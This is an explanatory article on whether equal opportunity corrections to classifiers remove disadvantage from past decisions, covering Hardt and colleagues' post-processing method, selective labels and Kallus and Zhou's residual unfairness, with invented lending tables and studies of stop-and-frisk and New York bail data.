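# Can Equal Opportunity Corrections Undo the Disadvantage Left by Earlier Decisions?

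## Equal opportunity as a rule for classifiers

A classifier is a rule, usually one that a computer has learned from past cases, for accepting or refusing people who seek, for example, a loan, a job, a university place or release on bail. An equal opportunity correction adjusts a finished classifier so that qualified people have the same chance of acceptance whichever group they belong to. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gave the correction its name and its standard form. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the chapter *Classification* of their textbook on fairness, trace similar ideas to educational testing in the 1960s and 1970s, when Robert Thorndike proposed different cut-offs for different groups.

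For twenty years, a hypothetical lender was stricter with applicants from group B than with applicants from group A, for example by requiring a longer credit history for the same loan. The lender now trains a model on its loan files, notices that the model refuses a larger share of B's good payers than of A's, and corrects it for equal opportunity. Whether this removes B's disadvantage depends partly on what the files contain and partly on how the disadvantage is defined.

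### The criteria, on one set of applicants

A person is qualified if their true outcome is the favourable one. For a lender, this means they would repay. Nobody can know this when the person applies, so the lender relies on a score, a model's estimate of the probability that the person is qualified. It accepts everyone whose score reaches a threshold it sets. The following counts for 900 applicants are invented. They include every applicant's true outcome, which no real lender has for the applicants it refuses.

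| Score | A, qualified | A, unqualified | B, qualified | B, unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 180 | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 90 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| 0.50 | 15 | 15 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.30 | 15 | 35 | 30 | 70 |
| All | 300 | 100 | 300 | 200 |

The score is accurate in both groups. In each, three quarters of the people who score 0.75 are qualified. But 75% of A's members are qualified, compared with 60% of B's, and B's qualified members tend to score lower than A's.

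Suppose the lender uses a threshold of 0.75 for everyone. It accepts 270 of the 300 qualified people in A and 180 of the 300 in B. Those shares, 90% and 60%, are the true positive rates. With the upright bar read as "among people who are":

True positive rate = P(accepted | qualified)

One minus this figure is the false negative rate, the share of qualified people whom the lender refuses. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it accepts, here 50% in A and 20% in B:

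False positive rate = P(accepted | unqualified)

(Credit modellers often call default the "positive" outcome, which swaps the names of the errors.) Three fairness criteria follow from these quantities.

- Equal opportunity: P(accepted | qualified, in A) = P(accepted | qualified, in B)
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity, and also P(accepted | unqualified, in A) = P(accepted | unqualified, in B)
- Demographic parity: P(accepted | in A) = P(accepted | in B)

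The single threshold fails all of them. Overall, the lender accepts 80% of A and 44% of B. The threshold already ignores group membership, so deleting the group column from the files would not have helped. In large data sets, deleting it achieves little anyway, because many other features are each slightly correlated with group membership and a model can infer it by combining them.

Demographic parity is the simplest of the three, and Hardt and colleagues object to it on two grounds. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each. And where qualification rates differ, demographic parity would rule out even a perfect classifier, one that accepted exactly the people who repay. *Classification* extends the first objection with the example of a company that hires diligently from one group and carelessly,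 at the same rate, from another. The people hired carelessly do worse, which gives their group a bad track record. Equal opportunity avoids both problems by comparing only the qualified people in each group. It leaves out unqualified people on the view that a wrongful refusal denies someone an opportunity, while a wrongful acceptance does not.

### How the correction works

Hardt and colleagues leave the model unchanged and change only how its scores are turned into decisions, an approach called post-processing. The procedure has four steps.

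1. Take the finished score, and collect the score, group and true outcome of a set of people.
2. In each group separately, move the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom, and note the true and false positive rates at every stop. The curve that these pairs trace is the group's ROC curve.
3. For each possible true positive rate, find the threshold in each group that produces it.
4. Work out what each such set of thresholds costs the decision-maker in bad acceptances and missed good ones, and keep the cheapest.

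In the invented counts, thresholds of 0.90, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.30 give true positive rates of 60%, 90%, 95% and 100% in A, and 30%, 60%, 90% and 100% in B. Apart from accepting everybody, two pairs of thresholds equalise the rates exactly: 0.90 in A with 0.75 in B, and 0.75 in A with 0.50 in B. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 100 dollars, and a default costs 120 dollars in one scenario and 200 in another.

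| Thresholds | True positive rate, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | Accepted, A / B | Profit if a default costs 120 | Profit if a default costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 for both | 90% / 60% | 50% / 20% | 80% / 44% | 34,200 | 27,000 |
| A 0.75, B 0.50 | 90% / 90% | 50% / 65% | 80% / 80% | 32,400 | 18,000 |
| A 0.90, B 0.75 | 60% / 60% | 20% / 20% | 50% / 44% | 28,800 | 24,000 |

When a default costs 120 dollars, the cheapest correction lowers B's threshold, and 90 more qualified people in B get loans. When a default costs 200 dollars, the cheapest correction instead raises A's threshold. This equalizes the true positive rates at 60%, but no additional people in B get loans. Equal opportunity requires the two groups to have the same true positive rate, but the lender's costs determine what that rate is.

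Besides equal opportunity, lowering B's threshold happens to produce demographic parity, and raising A's happens to produce equalized odds. *Classification* proves that demographic parity and equalized odds exclude each other whenever qualification rates differ, so no rule that makes any use of the score could satisfy both here.

Real scores are usually fine-grained enough for one fixed threshold per group to reach any true positive rate. Where many people share a score, the lender may have to choose among them at random. Equalized odds requires randomness more often, because both the true and false positive rates must match and the groups' ROC curves may not meet at a useful point. Hardt and colleagues then give a group two thresholds. The lender accepts everyone above the upper one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and accepts those in between with a fixed probability. The drawback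 is that the lender must classify every group as poorly as it classifies the group for which its score works worst.

Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They counted people as in default if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months, and they imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. With one threshold for all races, the lender kept 99.3% of the greatest possible profit, but Black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to get a loan than their white or Asian counterparts. Equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the profit, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. The lender could therefore afford the correction, at least in a data set limited to people who already had credit accounts.

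They also defend the correction because it shifts some of the loss from a poor score onto the lender, who then has a reason to collect better data. Without it, a lender whose score sorts one group poorly turns away good payers in that group, and those applicants bear the loss. Applied to the best possible score, the method provably yields the best possible rule that satisfies the criterion. A common objection is that it openly uses group membership. With B's threshold at 0.50, an applicant who scores 0.50 gets a loan in B but is refused one in A.

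### What goes into the calculation

The method uses only the score, group and outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" and consider this partly a strength, since an outsider can check a secret commercial score without knowing how it works. But the method then depends on the outcomes being correct and the people on record being a fair sample of those to whom the new rule will apply. Hardt and colleagues themselves ask for a reliable outcome variable, and they present their criterion as a way to find problems that need a closer look, not as proof that a classifier is fair.

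The calculation does not depend on how people came to be qualified or unqualified. Hardt and colleagues demonstrate this with two imaginary worlds. In one, financial activity reflects a person's ability to repay in the same way in both groups, but repayment rates differ between the groups, so the most accurate score adds a bonus or a penalty for group membership, which looks like profiling. In the other, repayment depends on wealth alone, the groups differ in wealth, and the most accurate score is wealth. They choose the numbers so that outcomes, groups, most accurate scores and corrected scores have exactly the same joint distribution in both worlds. No test on those quantities can tell the worlds apart, and the correction does the same thing in each. Likewise, whether B's members are poorer because of twenty years of refused loans does not affect either threshold.

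Equal opportunity also doesn't account for people who never apply. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives an example in which a random half of a group's potential applicants decide not to apply. A classifier that satisfied equal opportunity before they dropped out still satisfies it, even if the bank discouraged them from applying.

### Two meanings of "undo"

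Undoing a group's disadvantage can mean treating equally qualified people equally from now on, or it can mean closing the gap in qualifications. In the invented counts, the correction fully achieves the first, since a qualified person in B has the same chance of a loan as a qualified person in A. It leaves the gap in qualifications unchanged, at 75% against 60%.

Both meanings have roots in philosophy, and *Relative notions of fairness* sorts the views by how far back they look. On a narrow view of equality of opportunity, decision-makers should treat people similarly if they are similar now. On a broad view, which the chapter associates with the philosopher John Rawls, society should give people of equal ability and ambition the same prospects throughout their lives, and the duty falls on public institutions such as schools far more than on any one lender. On a middle view, decision-makers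 themselves have a duty to discount differences in qualification that stem from past injustice, so that they don't add to the harm it caused. The chapter concedes that, taken to its limit, this view could require a bank to approve a large loan to someone who cannot repay it.

Equal opportunity in the technical sense does not fit neatly anywhere on this scale. The chapter lists equal error rates as a rough counterpart of the middle view, because the decision-maker bears the burden, but also calls them the hardest of the statistical criteria to tie to any moral idea. One reason for hesitation is that the criterion is based on people's current qualifications, however they came about. If earlier refusals left someone in B unable to repay, that person counts as unqualified and drops out of the comparison.

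### How past decisions reach the present

Such a person illustrates one way that old decisions affect new ones, by changing people's lives. A family that could not borrow did not buy the house or start the business, and may be a worse credit risk today for that reason. This effect can be present even when every line of the files is accurate. *Classification* notes that the usual mathematics of classification assumes that acting on a prediction cannot influence the outcome, so the mathematics does not account for this effect.

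Earlier decisions can also make the recorded outcomes wrong. If the lender used to phone late payers from A but immediately reported late payers from B as defaulters, some of the loans recorded as defaults in B would have been repaid if the borrowers had belonged to A. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* describes the same problem in hospital data. Recorded diagnoses can differ from patients' true conditions at random, which is label noise, or systematically, as when doctors underdiagnose a group, which is label bias. When outcomes are biased, the true positive rate is calculated among the people recorded as positive, who are not the same as the people who are truly positive.

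Old decisions also leave people out of the records, because the lender learns whether someone repays only if it made the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave the name "selective labels" to outcomes that are known only for people whom an earlier decision let through. Its main example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge has released that defendant. Medical researchers have known the problem for longer as verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to 1983 work on diagnostic tests whose accuracy researchers could check only in patients selected for a definitive examination. The problem is worse when the earlier decision-maker knew things that were never recorded, as when a judge sees the defendant in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective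 Labels* (2026) can then generally only place limits on how well an algorithm would have done, not calculate an exact figure.

Because of selective labels, the lender cannot compile a table like the invented one. The lender's files cover only the people it lent to (the training population), and those from B had to pass the stricter test. But it will use the corrected model on everyone who applies (the target population). Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, point out that the standard procedure equalises true positive rates only in the training population. They call the gap that remains among all applicants residual unfairness.

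## How harsher screening in the past survives the correction

Residual unfairness can arise even if the lender has dropped its old rule and has an accurate score for everyone. In an invented example, groups a and b each have 100 qualified applicants, of whom 40 score low, 30 score in the middle and 30 score high. Under its old policy, the lender approved all 100 from a. From b, it approved everyone with a middle or high score but only 10 of the 40 low scorers. Its files therefore contain 100 qualified people from a and 70 from b.

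| Score | a, all qualified | a, on record | b, all qualified | b, on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Middle | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Low | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 |

The lender now adopts one cut-off for both groups and accepts middle and high scorers. That covers 60 of the 100 qualified people in each group, so the true positive rates are already equal. In the lender's files, however, the rate is 60% for a (60 of 100) and 86% for b (60 of 70), so the lender concludes that the cut-off favours b. To bring b's recorded rate down to 60%, it accepts only 42 of the 70 people on record: the 30 high scorers and 12 of the 30 middle scorers. The new rule also refuses the 30 qualified people missing from b's files, because they all have low scores. It therefore accepts 42 of b's 100 qualified applicants and 60 of a's, which creates a gap of 18 percentage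 points between groups that the single cut-off had treated equally.

The lender could instead leave b's cut-off unchanged and raise a's rate to 86% by also accepting 26 of a's 40 low scorers. The gap is then even wider.

| Common rate in the files | True rate in a | True rate in b | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 21% | 9 |
| 60% | 60% | 42% | 18 |
| 86% | 86% | 60% | 26 |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 9 |
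| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Whatever common rate the lender picks, b does worse unless the lender accepts everybody or nobody. This is because the 30 missing people would repay but have low scores, so most rules that use the score would refuse them. They are not in the files, so b's recorded rate leaves out those refusals and is too high.

### The gap as a difference between two distortions

Kallus and Zhou describe such cases with two indicators. Z equals 1 for people in the training population, the people on record, and T equals 1 for people in the target population. If the lender will use the new rule on every applicant, T equals 1 for all of them. A child welfare agency creates the same structure when it trains a risk model only on the reports that its caseworkers chose to take further.

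Kallus and Zhou call the difference in true positive rates the inequity of opportunity. In any population E it is:

ε(E) = P(accepted | qualified, in a, E) − P(accepted | qualified, in b, E)

A positive ε means that qualified people in group b do worse. The correction sets ε to zero among the people on record. Residual unfairness is the value of ε in the target population after the correction.

Their Proposition 1 gives that value. For a group g and a threshold θ, let F(g, θ, Z=1) be the false negative rate among people on record and F(g, θ, T=1) the false negative rate in the target population. The distortion in the group's records is the difference:

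Δ(g, θ) = F(g, θ, Z=1) − F(g, θ, T=1)

Because the true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate, Δ is also the true positive rate in the target population minus the rate on record. It is negative when the recorded rate is too high. If the correction sets the thresholds θa and θb, then:

ε(T=1) = Δ(a, θa) − Δ(b, θb)

The gap in the target population is F(b, θb, T=1) − F(a, θa, T=1). The correction has made the two groups' recorded false negative rates equal, so adding a's rate and subtracting b's leaves the gap unchanged. Regrouping the terms gives the formula, Δ(a) − Δ(b). In the example, a's records are complete, so Δ(a) is zero, and Δ(b) is 42% minus 60%, or −18 points. The gap is therefore 0 − (−18) = 18 points.

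Distorted records therefore do no harm if both groups' rates are off by the same amount at the thresholds the lender uses. The number of missing people also does not alone determine whether the correction works. If the lender had rejected 30 of b's 100 qualified applicants at random, the remaining 70 would have had roughly the same mix of scores as the full 100, and the correction would have worked.

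### When the group that faced harsher screening loses again

Proposition 1 holds whatever the old decisions were like, so it does not show who loses. To determine that, Kallus and Zhou use first-order stochastic dominance, a way to express that one population's scores are higher overall than another's. One population dominates another if, at every cut-off, the share of its members below the cut-off is no larger. Put differently, the members of the two populations can be paired so that nobody in the lower population has a better score than their partner. This is stricter than having a higher average.

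In the example, the scores of b's qualified people on record dominate the scores of b's qualified people as a whole. Of those on record, 14% score low, compared with 40% overall, and 57% score low or in the middle, compared with 70% overall.

Kallus and Zhou call the difference in past treatment "disparate benefit of the doubt". In its strong form, the qualified people on record in a score no higher overall than all qualified people in a, those on record in b score no lower overall than all qualified people in b, and the scores differ in at least one of the groups. By Proposition 2, no equal opportunity correction based on the records will then leave b's qualified members better off than a's, and at least one will leave them worse off. By Proposition 3, if the records of both groups are distorted at every threshold between 0 and 1, every correction leaves b's qualified members worse off,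 except the trivial ones that accept or refuse everybody. Both results follow from Proposition 1, because Δ(a) cannot be negative and Δ(b) cannot be positive.

For a lender, the strong form means that it went further down the ranking of creditworthy applicants in a than in b. With police stops, the favourable outcome is innocence and people enter the records by being stopped, so harsher treatment brings people into the records instead of keeping them out. Police are harsher on b if they stop members of b who look innocent but stop only members of a who look suspicious. The innocent members of b on record then look more innocent than b's innocent members in general, and the correction sets too high a bar for leaving someone in b alone.

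The strong form is rare, though, because it requires odd behaviour from the earlier decision-maker. A lender that cares at all about repayment will tend to approve the higher scorers in both groups, so in both a and b the qualified people on record will score higher than qualified people in general. Likewise, police who act on suspicion will tend to stop the more suspicious-looking innocent people in every group. Kallus and Zhou allow that prejudice can be overt or irrational enough to produce the strong form, but they expect that the distortions will usually run in the same direction and differ in size.

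Suppose the old lender had also turned away 10 of a's 40 low scorers. Its files would then contain 90 qualified people from a and 70 from b. Equalising the recorded rates at 60% would mean accepting 54 of a's 100 qualified applicants and 42 of b's. The distortions are −6 and −18 points, which leaves b 12 points behind. Stricter screening of a narrows the gap, but b is still disadvantaged because the lender screened it more strictly than a.

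Proposition 4 covers this weak form. It requires a range of thresholds over which every value of Δ(a) is greater than every value of Δ(b). The comparison has to cover different thresholds because the correction usually sets a different one for each group. If both groups' thresholds fall within the range, b ends up worse off. Proposition 5 makes the condition easier to meet where a's qualified people on record have higher scores overall than b's. In that case a's threshold is always at least as high as b's, so the condition only has to hold for such pairs of thresholds. The guarantee applies only within the range, and outside it b may or may not end up worse off.

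The same holds for unqualified people. A past decision-maker may have scrutinised the unqualified members of one group more closely than those of another, which Kallus and Zhou call disparate suspicion. An equalized odds correction has to match both error rates, and either kind of imbalance is enough to make it fail, which disadvantages the same group as before.

The lender would not discover the gap by following up its new loans. It learns the outcomes only of people the new rule accepts, and because all of them are accepted, the true positive rate among them is 100% in both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal opportunity gap among currently accepted people is always zero, whatever it is in the population. They also find that a gap of zero among accepted people does not guarantee a gap of zero overall for two other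 criteria that depend on outcomes, equal accuracy and equal qualification rates.

### What missing at random adds

The propositions hold for any score, good or bad, and for any reason why people are missing from the data. Missing at random is a further assumption that, given the recorded features and group, being on record does not depend on the outcome. In lending, this means that among applicants from the same group with identical files, those the lender approved repay as often as those it refused would have. With enough data, the score from a model trained on approved applicants then estimates the right probability of repayment for refused applicants as well.

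Under the assumption, a low score means a low chance of repaying, not just a resemblance to approved people who tended not to repay. Benefit of the doubt then refers to actual creditworthiness. The assumption also makes it possible to repair the record by giving more weight to the people in it who resemble those missing from it.

Building a better model would not remove the 18-point gap. A lender whose records satisfy the assumption can have a perfect score and still produce the gap, because the error enters when the lender counts true positives, after the model is finished.

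The assumption can fail even if the people who made the old decisions could not see the outcomes in advance, which is Kallus and Zhou's reason for considering it appropriate for loans, bail and their other examples. For example, judges see defendants in person. If demeanour in court predicts who comes back for trial, and nobody writes it down, then released defendants differ from detained defendants with the same file. Kallus and Zhou also mention an exception in lending, where applicants who find a loan elsewhere drop out of the lender's records, and whether they can find one depends on their creditworthiness. Where the assumption fails, the score can be wrong for the missing people. It can even be wrong in b's favour (the bias reversal result), since b's approved members may have passed a stricter test on things the files omit.

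### Simulated loans and real credit cards

Kallus and Zhou tested the weak form on 100,000 simulated loan applicants, half from a privileged group and half from an underprivileged one. Each applicant has two standardised features, the number of bank accounts, which raises the chance of repayment, and the number of delinquent payments, which lowers it. The underprivileged group has fewer accounts and more delinquencies on average. Under the simulation's formula, an applicant with the privileged group's average features has a 73% chance of repaying, compared with 27% for an applicant with the underprivileged group's average features. The old lender approves applicants at random, with a probability that follows the same formula, so people who are more likely to repay are more likely to get a loan.

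This earlier lender isn't prejudiced and approves people according to their prospects of repaying. But because qualified members of the underprivileged group tend to have lower scores, more of them are missing from the records. Kallus and Zhou corrected for equal opportunity using only the approved applicants. Every correction with a common true positive rate between 0.58 and 0.95 on those records, the range in which the conditions of Proposition 4 hold, left the underprivileged group worse off among all applicants. For any given threshold in the privileged group, correcting on approved applicants also set a higher threshold for the underprivileged group than equal opportunity among all applicants required.

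The simulation therefore gives reason to worry even about lenders with no history of prejudice. It does not show how large the gap is for real lenders, because Kallus and Zhou chose the formula.

Kallus and Zhou also used real credit card data, which W. H. Greene published in 1992. Payment outcomes exist only for accepted applicants, so they treated the accepted applicants as the full population and hid some of them. They split the cardholders into two groups at the median age of about 32. When they hid the tenth with the lowest incomes, corrections based on the rest disadvantaged the younger group over a range of thresholds. When they hid the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, corrections disadvantaged the older group instead. Younger people had lower incomes (the correlation between income and being young was −0.32) but also smaller households, so income per dependent had almost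 no relation to age (a correlation of 0.03).

The choice between the two rules decides which group loses, even though neither mentions age and a lender might well regard them as interchangeable. To predict which group residual unfairness will harm, one therefore has to know which qualified people the old rule kept out and how they would have scored, not just which group is poorer.

### Stop and frisk in New York

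The paper's main empirical case is stop, question and frisk, a programme that let New York police stop people in public on reasonable suspicion, question them and possibly search them. Reasonable suspicion is a lower standard than the probable cause required for an arrest. Police stopped around 600,000 people in 2011, and about 90% of stops produced no evidence of a crime. The plaintiffs in *Floyd v. City of New York* challenged the programme for discriminating by race and national origin.

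Officers filed a report on every stop but none on people they did not stop. Kallus and Zhou imagine a police force that uses the reports to learn whom to stop in future. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to the stops for suspected criminal possession of a weapon. The model predicts innocence, meaning that a search would find no weapon. Innocence is the favourable outcome here, and acceptance means that police leave the person alone. A false negative is an innocent person whom police target, and a false positive is an armed person whom they miss. Kallus and Zhou then used the stop reports to correct the model for equal opportunity and, separately, for equalized odds.

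Kallus and Zhou used the city's residents as the target population. They matched census blocks to police precincts and took the racial make-up of each precinct from the 2010 American Community Survey. They weighted each stop by the share of city residents who were of the stopped person's race and lived in that precinct, divided by the share of stops that involved people of that race in that precinct. For example, if police rarely stopped white people in a mostly white precinct, each such stop counted for more. They capped the weights at 10 and used them to estimate how the corrected rules would treat the city as a whole.

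| Group | Equal opportunity: innocents targeted | Equal opportunity: armed people missed | Equalized odds: innocents targeted | Equalized odds: armed people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the stop reports, every group | 11% | 13–26% | 14% | 20% |
| City, white | 11% | 20% | 15% | 22% |
| City, Black | 14% | 13% | 17% | 15% |
| City, Black Hispanic | 15% | 22% | 19% | 15% |
| City, other | 16% | 12% | 17% | 18% |
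| City, white Hispanic | 20% | 11% | 22% | 12% |

On the stop reports, the equal opportunity rule wrongly targets 11% of innocent people in every group. In the city, the estimated rate is still 11% for white residents, but it is 14% to 15% for Black residents, 16% for the "other" category and 20% for white Hispanic residents. In the terms of Proposition 1, the distortion in the records is zero for the white group, to the nearest percentage point, and 9 points for the white Hispanic group, which accounts for the whole gap between the two groups' rates in the city.

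Equalized odds reduces the gap between innocent white and white Hispanic people from 9 points to 7, and between innocent white and Black people from 3 to 2. Innocent Black Hispanic people remain 4 points behind innocent white people. Kallus and Zhou attribute the smaller gaps to the extra randomness that equalized odds requires, which makes decisions depend less on what officers recorded. Innocent people don't benefit from this, because police would target a larger share of them in every group. Equalized odds also requires equal miss rates for armed people, but the rule achieves this only on the stop reports, where it misses 20% of armed people in every group. In the city, it misses an estimated 22% of armed white residents and only 12% of armed white Hispanic residents.

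### How far to trust the estimates for the city

The weights adjust only for race and precinct. Kallus and Zhou assume that the model's other features are the same for stopped and unstopped people of the same race in the same precinct. These features include 30 indicators of the officer's reasons for suspicion. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), which examines frisk decisions in the same programme, lists "furtive movements", a "suspicious bulge" and evasive responses to questioning among the reasons officers recorded.

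The assumption is hard to defend for features like these. Most residents have no suspicious bulge, and people no officer has questioned have not given evasive answers. In effect, the estimates describe a city where everyone looks as suspicious as the people police stopped in their precinct. The figures of 11% and 20% are therefore poor forecasts of how many innocent New Yorkers such a rule would single out.

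The differences between groups are less certain too. The weights give most influence to places where police stopped few members of a group relative to its population. If officers in those places stopped people only on strong grounds, the innocent people they stopped looked unusually suspicious, and the weighted false negative rate rises for a reason unrelated to ordinary residents. This could exaggerate the gap for one group and hide it for another.

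Kallus and Zhou also assume that the remaining features are not proxies for discrimination, though their appendix gives reason to doubt this. Judge Scheindlin pointed out in the *Floyd* case that some recorded reasons for a stop might be such proxies, and Kallus and Zhou cite furtive movement as one recorded reason. If officers see furtive movements more readily in Black pedestrians, innocent Black people appear more suspicious in the data than they are, and no weighting by precinct will remove this distortion.

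The numbers also have some smaller problems. A stop need not lead to a frisk, so a report of no weapon may only mean that nobody looked. A precinct's residents only roughly represent the people on its streets, especially in areas with many commuters and visitors. The cap of 10 limits the adjustment where stops were rarest relative to population. Kallus and Zhou give no margins of error, which matters more for the 3-point gap between white and Black innocents than for the 9-point gap. The study is good evidence that equal error rates on stop reports need not carry over to another population, but weak evidence of the size of the gap among New Yorkers.

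Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, a study of Californian policing, object that comparing error rates between groups suffers from "the problem of inframarginality". An error rate depends on the risks of everyone in a group, including people far from the threshold, so two groups can face an identical standard and have different error rates. The lender's single threshold of 0.75, for example, gave true positive rates of 90% in A and 60% in B. By this argument, the 9-point gap does not prove that the rule holds white Hispanic residents to a harsher standard than white ones. But the argument does not justify the lender's correction in the example of a and b. That correction replaces a common cut-off with a stricter one for b, so b loses whether fairness is judged by error rates or by thresholds.

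### Other measurements of the effect

We can set limits on a group's true positive rate without any assumption about the missing people. If a share m of the group's qualified members is missing and the recorded true positive rate is r, the rate among all qualified members lies between (1 − m)r, if the rule would refuse all the missing people, and (1 − m)r + m, if it would accept them all. In the example, m is 30% and r is 60% for b, so the rate could be anything from 42% to 72%. The actual rate is 42%, which is the worst case.

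In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) used more elaborate methods to run worst-case calculations of this kind on 14 datasets that fairness researchers commonly use. They judged that 85% of the datasets suffer from selection bias. When they allowed up to 5% of people to be missing from the Adult dataset and up to 5% of outcomes to be wrong, the upper limit on the violation of equalized odds reached its maximum possible value, even for a classifier that satisfied equalized odds on the dataset. A small share of the population can have this much effect because it may be a large share of the qualified people in a small group. Demographic parity was less sensitive because it does not depend on outcomes. These results are worst cases rather than estimates, and Fawkes and colleagues conclude that an audit needs assumptions specific to its context to be very informative.

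Data from a real bank support one step in Kallus and Zhou's argument. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, used 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, of which 44.9% led to a loan. People from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of applicants and 19.7% of borrowers. Nobody knows whether applicants who did not get a loan would have defaulted, so the researchers simulated loan decisions and defaults for everyone, using models fitted to the real decisions and defaults. They then trained scoring models by several methods. With every method, the difference between disadvantaged and other regions was smaller among funded applicants than among all applicants.

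We would expect that if screening makes the groups on record more alike than the groups that applied. But the experiment measured average predicted risk, not the true positive rate. The simulated defaults also satisfied the missing-at-random assumption by design, so the experiment could not test it.

Researchers can observe more of the missing outcomes in courts. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) studied misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before trial, in 595,186 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. The city assigns cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release far more people than others. If a judge released everybody, researchers could see the outcomes of a representative set of defendants. No judge does, so they plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's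 release rate, separately for white and Black defendants, and extended the curves to a release rate of 100%.

They applied this method to an algorithm that did not use race and recommended release for 73% of defendants, the same rate as judges. It recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Calculating this gap from released defendants alone gave a figure 1.2 points lower, a marginally statistically significant difference, and so understated Black defendants' disadvantage by about a seventh. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the scope for this bias was small.

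Their result is only indirectly about equal opportunity. The 7.9-point figure averages the gap among defendants who would commit misconduct and the gap among those who would not. Equal opportunity concerns the second group, whose gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero at the actual release rate. The algorithm was also uncorrected, so the comparison shows how far the records distort a gap but not what would remain after a correction.

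Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, come closer to a direct test. Using 567,687 cases from the same courts, they trained a conventional model on released defendants. On average, it gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They then tried to remove the difference in three ways, each time using only the outcomes of released defendants, as a court unaware of the problem would. They used the variation between judges to estimate how much of the difference remained among all defendants.

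| Model | Difference in risk scores, all defendants (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Features adjusted before training | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Model constrained during training | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Scores adjusted after training | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Corrections based on the selected records therefore removed at least 84% of the difference. Arnold and colleagues describe the remainder as small and statistically insignificant, although an estimate of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2 is borderline. All three estimates go against Black defendants, as Kallus and Zhou would predict, but they are far smaller than the 3-to-9-point gaps in the stop-and-frisk study.

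The comparison is not exact, because these corrections equalise average scores, and two groups with equal averages can still have unequal true positive rates (the share of qualified people who score above a threshold). The estimates also depend on extending the curves beyond the most lenient judges, some of whom released 85% of defendants or more. Misconduct includes new arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol.

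Even so, this is the best available measurement of what a correction on selected records leaves behind, and Proposition 1 may explain why so little was left. New York's judges released 76% of white defendants and 69% of Black defendants, so the records cover most of both groups. If judges screened the two groups in broadly similar ways, the distortions largely cancel. A lender that spent twenty years approving most applicants from one group and few from the other cannot count on the distortions canceling.

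## Which forms of past bias the correction removes, keeps or reverses

A group's records also stay undistorted if the old bias had nothing to do with its members' features. Suppose every qualified member of B had the same chance, k, of entering the lender's files as qualified, whatever their features, and the lender never recorded an unqualified member as qualified. For any new rule based on those features, the true positive rate that the lender calculates for B is then:

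P(accepted | recorded as qualified) = P(accepted and recorded as qualified | qualified) / P(recorded as qualified | qualified)

= k × P(accepted | qualified) / k = P(accepted | qualified)

Because k cancels, a correction that equalises the recorded rates also equalises the true ones. This holds whether the other qualified people are missing from the files or are listed as defaulters.

Suppose that, among the same 500 invented applicants from B, the lender wrongly recorded a third of the good loans at each score as defaults.

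| Score | Would repay | Would default | Recorded as repaid | Recorded as default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.50 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 120 |
| 0.30 | 30 | 70 | 20 | 80 |
| All | 300 | 200 | 200 | 300 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the recorded true positive rate is 60% (120 of 200), which matches the actual rate (180 of 300). At 0.50, both are 90%. However, the recorded false positive rate at 0.75 is 33% (100 of 300), while the actual rate is 20%, so an equalized odds correction would fail.

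The false defaults still deprive qualified people of loans, because they change which correction looks most profitable. When a default costs 120 dollars, the best correction on the true outcomes accepts 90% of the qualified people in each group and earns 32,400 dollars. In the falsified files, that correction appears to earn only 12,600 dollars, while accepting 60% appears to earn 15,600, so the lender accepts 60%. Qualified people in both groups still have the same chance of getting a loan, but 90 more of them in each group are refused, and the lender actually earns 28,800 dollars.

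*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) proves a general version of this result. If a past decision-maker marked a fixed share of a disadvantaged group's qualified members as unqualified, a rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded labels also satisfies it on the true ones, but the thresholds rise for both groups. Liao and Naghizadeh tested this on the American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used, by understating the repayment rates of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity still held, but a lender with no fairness requirement would have refused every Black applicant even when the understatement was fairly small.

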